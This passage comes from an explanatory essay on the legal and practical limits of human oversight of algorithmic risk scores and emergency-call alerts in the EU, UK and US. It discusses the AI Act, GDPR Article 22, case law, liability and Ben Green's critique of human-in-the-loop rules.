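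Article 14 requires developers to design a system so that the people who oversee it can understand its limits, interpret its output and stop it. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, and to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. The organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

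Article 14 gives the power to override to whoever oversees the system, who need not be the call taker. A Danish centre could perhaps order its call takers to obey every cardiac arrest alert, provided that the doctor on duty could cancel the response. A rule that left nobody able to cancel in time would be much harder to justify. So the Act seems to allow a default response that can be cancelled quickly, but not the strictest version of the idea that Zicari and colleagues raised, in which accurate alerts would leave no room for discretion. No court has yet ruled on this. Article 14 doesn't forbid a centre from asking staff to give reasons for an override.

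The Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. Scripted protocols like the MPDS and NHS Pathways would therefore probably fall outside the Act, even though NHS Pathways restricts its call takers far more than Copenhagen's detector does.

The high-risk list doesn't name child protection, but it does include systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services. In examples published by the European Commission, a score for housing or unemployment benefit is high-risk if it "materially influences" the decision. A score that helps decide which families receive support might fall under this entry. A score for choosing whom to investigate is less clearly covered, since an investigation is not a benefit that families apply for.

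### When a score counts as the decision

European data protection law covers child protection scores whether or not they involve AI. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards. Under the first two, the person can still ask for a human to intervene and contest the decision. The preamble adds that such decisions should not concern a child.

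The word "solely" seems to give agencies an easy way to avoid the rule. As Ben Green (2021) pointed out in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, they could have someone rubber-stamp whatever the computer produced.

The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023. A woman in Germany had been refused a loan after SCHUFA, a credit information company, gave the lender a poor score for her. She asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, but the company cited trade secrecy and gave her only general information. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. But the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time.

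The Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the lender would have to explain the score to borrowers without knowing how SCHUFA had calculated it, and SCHUFA would have no duty to explain it.

The same reasoning could apply to a child protection agency whose staff nearly always follow a score when deciding whom to investigate. It would be less likely to cover an agency like Allegheny County, where staff often overrode even the strictest default. An agency that ordered its screeners to follow the score would be moving towards the kind of decision that Article 22 restricts. (The county is outside the GDPR's reach, but a European agency that copied its tool would not be.)

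### The United Kingdom

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. The relevant provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect in February 2026. They permit many significant decisions without human involvement, as long as the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. A stricter rule still applies to decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, which child protection files usually contain.

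A decision counts as solely automated in Britain if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. That should include decisions where a manager approves a list of scores without reading the files. The test is harder to apply when a call taker chooses all the answers but can't change the result, and no court seems to have decided that question. British courts may consider the SCHUFA ruling but don't have to follow it.

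Section 47 of the Children Act 1989, which predates these tools, requires a council in England or Wales to make enquiries when it has "reasonable cause to suspect" that a child is suffering, or likely to suffer, significant harm. The council still has that duty if the caller has described something alarming but the tool gives a low score. A high score might contribute to suspicion, but the council would still need to explain why the suspicion was reasonable.

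England's main guidance, *Working Together to Safeguard Children*, leaves the assessment to the social worker's judgement but sets time limits. Under the 2023 edition, a social worker should decide on the next steps within one working day of a referral and should normally finish an assessment within 45 working days. If it takes longer, the social worker should record why. This is a modest form of override with a written reason, applied to a deadline. The guidance is close to what Munro wanted because it has dropped the old distinction between initial and core assessments, although it keeps a national time limit.

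Equality law adds a duty to check the tool itself. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police over live facial recognition, partly because the force had not done all it reasonably could to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. Officers checked possible matches before acting on them, but the court did not accept this as a substitute for testing the software. Councils have the same equality duty, so a council that bought a risk score could not rely on its social workers to notice any bias.

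### The United States: grants with conditions

American federal law has no general equivalent of Article 14 or Article 22 for child protection scores, and the federal government is encouraging states to adopt such scores. The Administration for Children and Families' *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026), a March issue brief, argues that predictive models are more accurate and consistent than the forms most agencies use, and take less work.

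In August the same federal agency awarded $6 million to ten jurisdictions for three-year pilots: Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation. There were 21 applications, according to StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions*. Some jurisdictions will use models to sort hotline calls, while others plan to use them for foster placements or paperwork. States that did not receive an award can still claim half of certain costs from the federal government.

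The Administration for Children and Families' funding notice, *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026), mentions overrides only briefly. Agencies must explain how they will set their risk thresholds and check that these suit the area, "including opportunities for clinical overrides". So each pilot has to consider overrides, but the agency can choose who may make them, in which direction, and how they are recorded. Agencies must also monitor and recalibrate their models and plan an evaluation.

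The notice bars agencies, as far as the law permits, from spending the money on research related to diversity, equity and inclusion, which may make evaluation harder. Yet it also calls for applicants to show experience in reducing bias. An agency might reasonably be unsure whether the grant could fund a study of whether overrides widen racial gaps, as they did among judges in Kentucky.

Most national standards for 911 centres are voluntary unless a state or a contract adopts them. The National Emergency Number Association's standard is to answer 90 percent of calls within 15 seconds. Its joint standard with APCO, the other main professional body, recommends that centres review at least 2 percent of calls. Such standards deal mainly with speed, training and review. The rule on overriding often comes from the company or academy behind the protocol, as with the MPDS, or from the centre's medical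 director. An American call taker's freedom to depart from a tool may therefore depend more on a software licence than on the law.

### Who answers for an ignored alert, or an obeyed wrong one?

Employers usually pay when an employee's negligence harms someone, so lawsuits rarely seek money from the call taker personally. Whether anyone can sue depends on the service.

In England, an ambulance service can owe the patient a duty of care once it accepts a 999 call. The Court of Appeal established this in 2000 in the case of a woman whose ambulance took about 40 minutes to arrive during an asthma attack. In 2018 the Supreme Court held a hospital liable because its receptionist had given a man with a head injury misleading information about how long he would wait. The court judged the receptionist by the standard of a competent and well-informed person doing that job, rather than that of a doctor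 or nurse.

By analogy, a call taker who used her protocol properly would have a good defence even if the child died. If the protocol were unreasonable, a court would instead ask whether the service should have been using it. A call taker who ignored an alert would need to show that a competent colleague might have done the same with the same information.

The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2019 and again in 2023 that investigating or monitoring a family doesn't by itself make a council liable in negligence for harm that somebody else inflicts on a child, though families may have claims under human rights law. In 1989 the United States Supreme Court held that the state had no constitutional duty to protect Joshua DeShaney, a four-year-old boy in Wisconsin whose father beat him so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. Caseworkers had repeatedly recorded suspicions that the father was beating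 him, but had left him at home. Many US states also shield 911 centres from lawsuits unless the negligence was gross.

The software's developer may also be liable. Under an EU directive that member states must apply from 9 December 2026, software counts as a product, and people can claim compensation for injuries caused by defects in it. A detector isn't necessarily defective because it misses some cardiac arrests, since all detectors miss some. It would be easier to argue that a detector was defective if it stopped working on certain calls without alerting anyone.

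Social workers can be blamed for a child's death even when the law doesn't hold them liable. In 2016, prosecutors in Los Angeles charged four social workers with child abuse and falsifying records after the killing of Gabriel Fernandez, an eight-year-old whose family the county had investigated. An appeals court threw out the charges in 2020, after the four had spent years facing possible prison sentences. Their colleagues could easily have concluded that the safest decision for themselves was the one that would look best in the case file.

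Automated alerts make this worse because they leave a record. If a call taker ignored 100 doubtful alerts like those in the Copenhagen trial, about three would turn out to be cardiac arrests, and the log would contain each warning she had ignored. If she obeyed all 100, she would send about 97 unnecessary responses. One of them might delay an ambulance for somebody who then died, but an inquest would probably blame a shortage of ambulances. So she has a strong personal reason to obey even when obeying does more harm than good, and she will treat the alert as an order although it is officially advice.

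A manager can reduce this pressure without changing the formal rule. Many agencies review overrides but not decisions to follow the tool, so staff learn that they only have to defend overrides. Auditing a sample of both would help. So would judging each decision by what the call taker knew during the call, as Munro proposed for social workers.

### Do oversight rules assume a skill that people lack?

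Green thinks that the usual legal remedy, keeping a human in charge, mostly gives false reassurance. He examined 41 laws, proposals and official documents from around the world. Of these, 20 restricted solely automated decisions, 14 stressed human discretion, and 7 required the human's part to be "meaningful". Very few cited evidence that people could do what the policy expected of them.

His first argument is that they usually can't. In most of the experiments he reviews, people were poor at telling good algorithmic advice from bad, and tended to override recommendations they should have followed. Training reduced automation bias but did not remove it, and explanations sometimes made people trust wrong advice more. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges made the opposite mistake, often overriding recommendations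 for release to keep people in jail.

Green attributes part of the problem to the task staff are given. An agency buys an algorithm because it predicts better than its staff, then asks the same staff to catch the algorithm's mistakes, even though judging whether a prediction is right can be harder than making one.

His second argument is that if a person has the final word, an agency can take credit for the algorithm when things go well and blame the person when they don't. After Detroit police arrested an innocent man because of a false facial recognition match, the software companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had said that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time.

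American child protection officials now make two claims that Green finds suspicious in combination. The federal issue brief promotes predictive models partly because manual forms are prone to "human error and influence". But Alex Adams, who heads the agency that published it, told StateScoop that the models should never replace the decisions of "highly skilled, highly valued humans". The two claims are compatible if people and models make different mistakes, but showing this requires evidence from each agency, not just a general assurance that staff remain in charge.

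Green's argument is open to several good objections. Much of his evidence comes from laboratory experiments, policing and the criminal courts, where the person often has little relevant information that the algorithm lacks, whereas child protection screeners have the caller's account. In Allegheny County, screeners partly corrected the software's faulty scores, which Green acknowledges as an exception. The later Colorado trial by Grimon and Mills suggests that children fared better when teams could see a score and were free to ignore it. Copenhagen's call takers were also a useful check on the alerts, which were much less likely to be right in calls where the call takers had seen no need to act.

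Green also argues that if policymakers don't trust an algorithm without a large number of overrides, the agency should improve it or stop using it. This is too strict for alerts about rare events. A good call taker would reject most of the Copenhagen detector's alerts, but it could still be worth using for the few cardiac arrests she would otherwise have missed.

Some oversight doesn't require staff to predict better than the software. A person can notice that a server has failed, that the records belong to a different family with the same surname, or that a caller is speaking a language the system can't process. An agency could let staff override the software in such cases even if they couldn't improve on its scores when it was working normally.

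Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green wants it to justify that use in writing, with evidence that the planned form of human oversight works, and then win public approval. He lists supervisor approval and written reasons for overrides among the measures that researchers still need to evaluate. He also sees promise in asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion. The Douglas County teams worked in roughly that order, and most of them then explained the score away, so this order may protect people's independence but make the tool irrelevant.

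The AI Act partly matches his proposal. Before using a high-risk system like those that classify emergency calls, a public body will have to assess its effects on people's rights, describe how human oversight will work, and notify a regulator of the results. It won't have to show that the oversight improves decisions, and the public won't get a vote on it.
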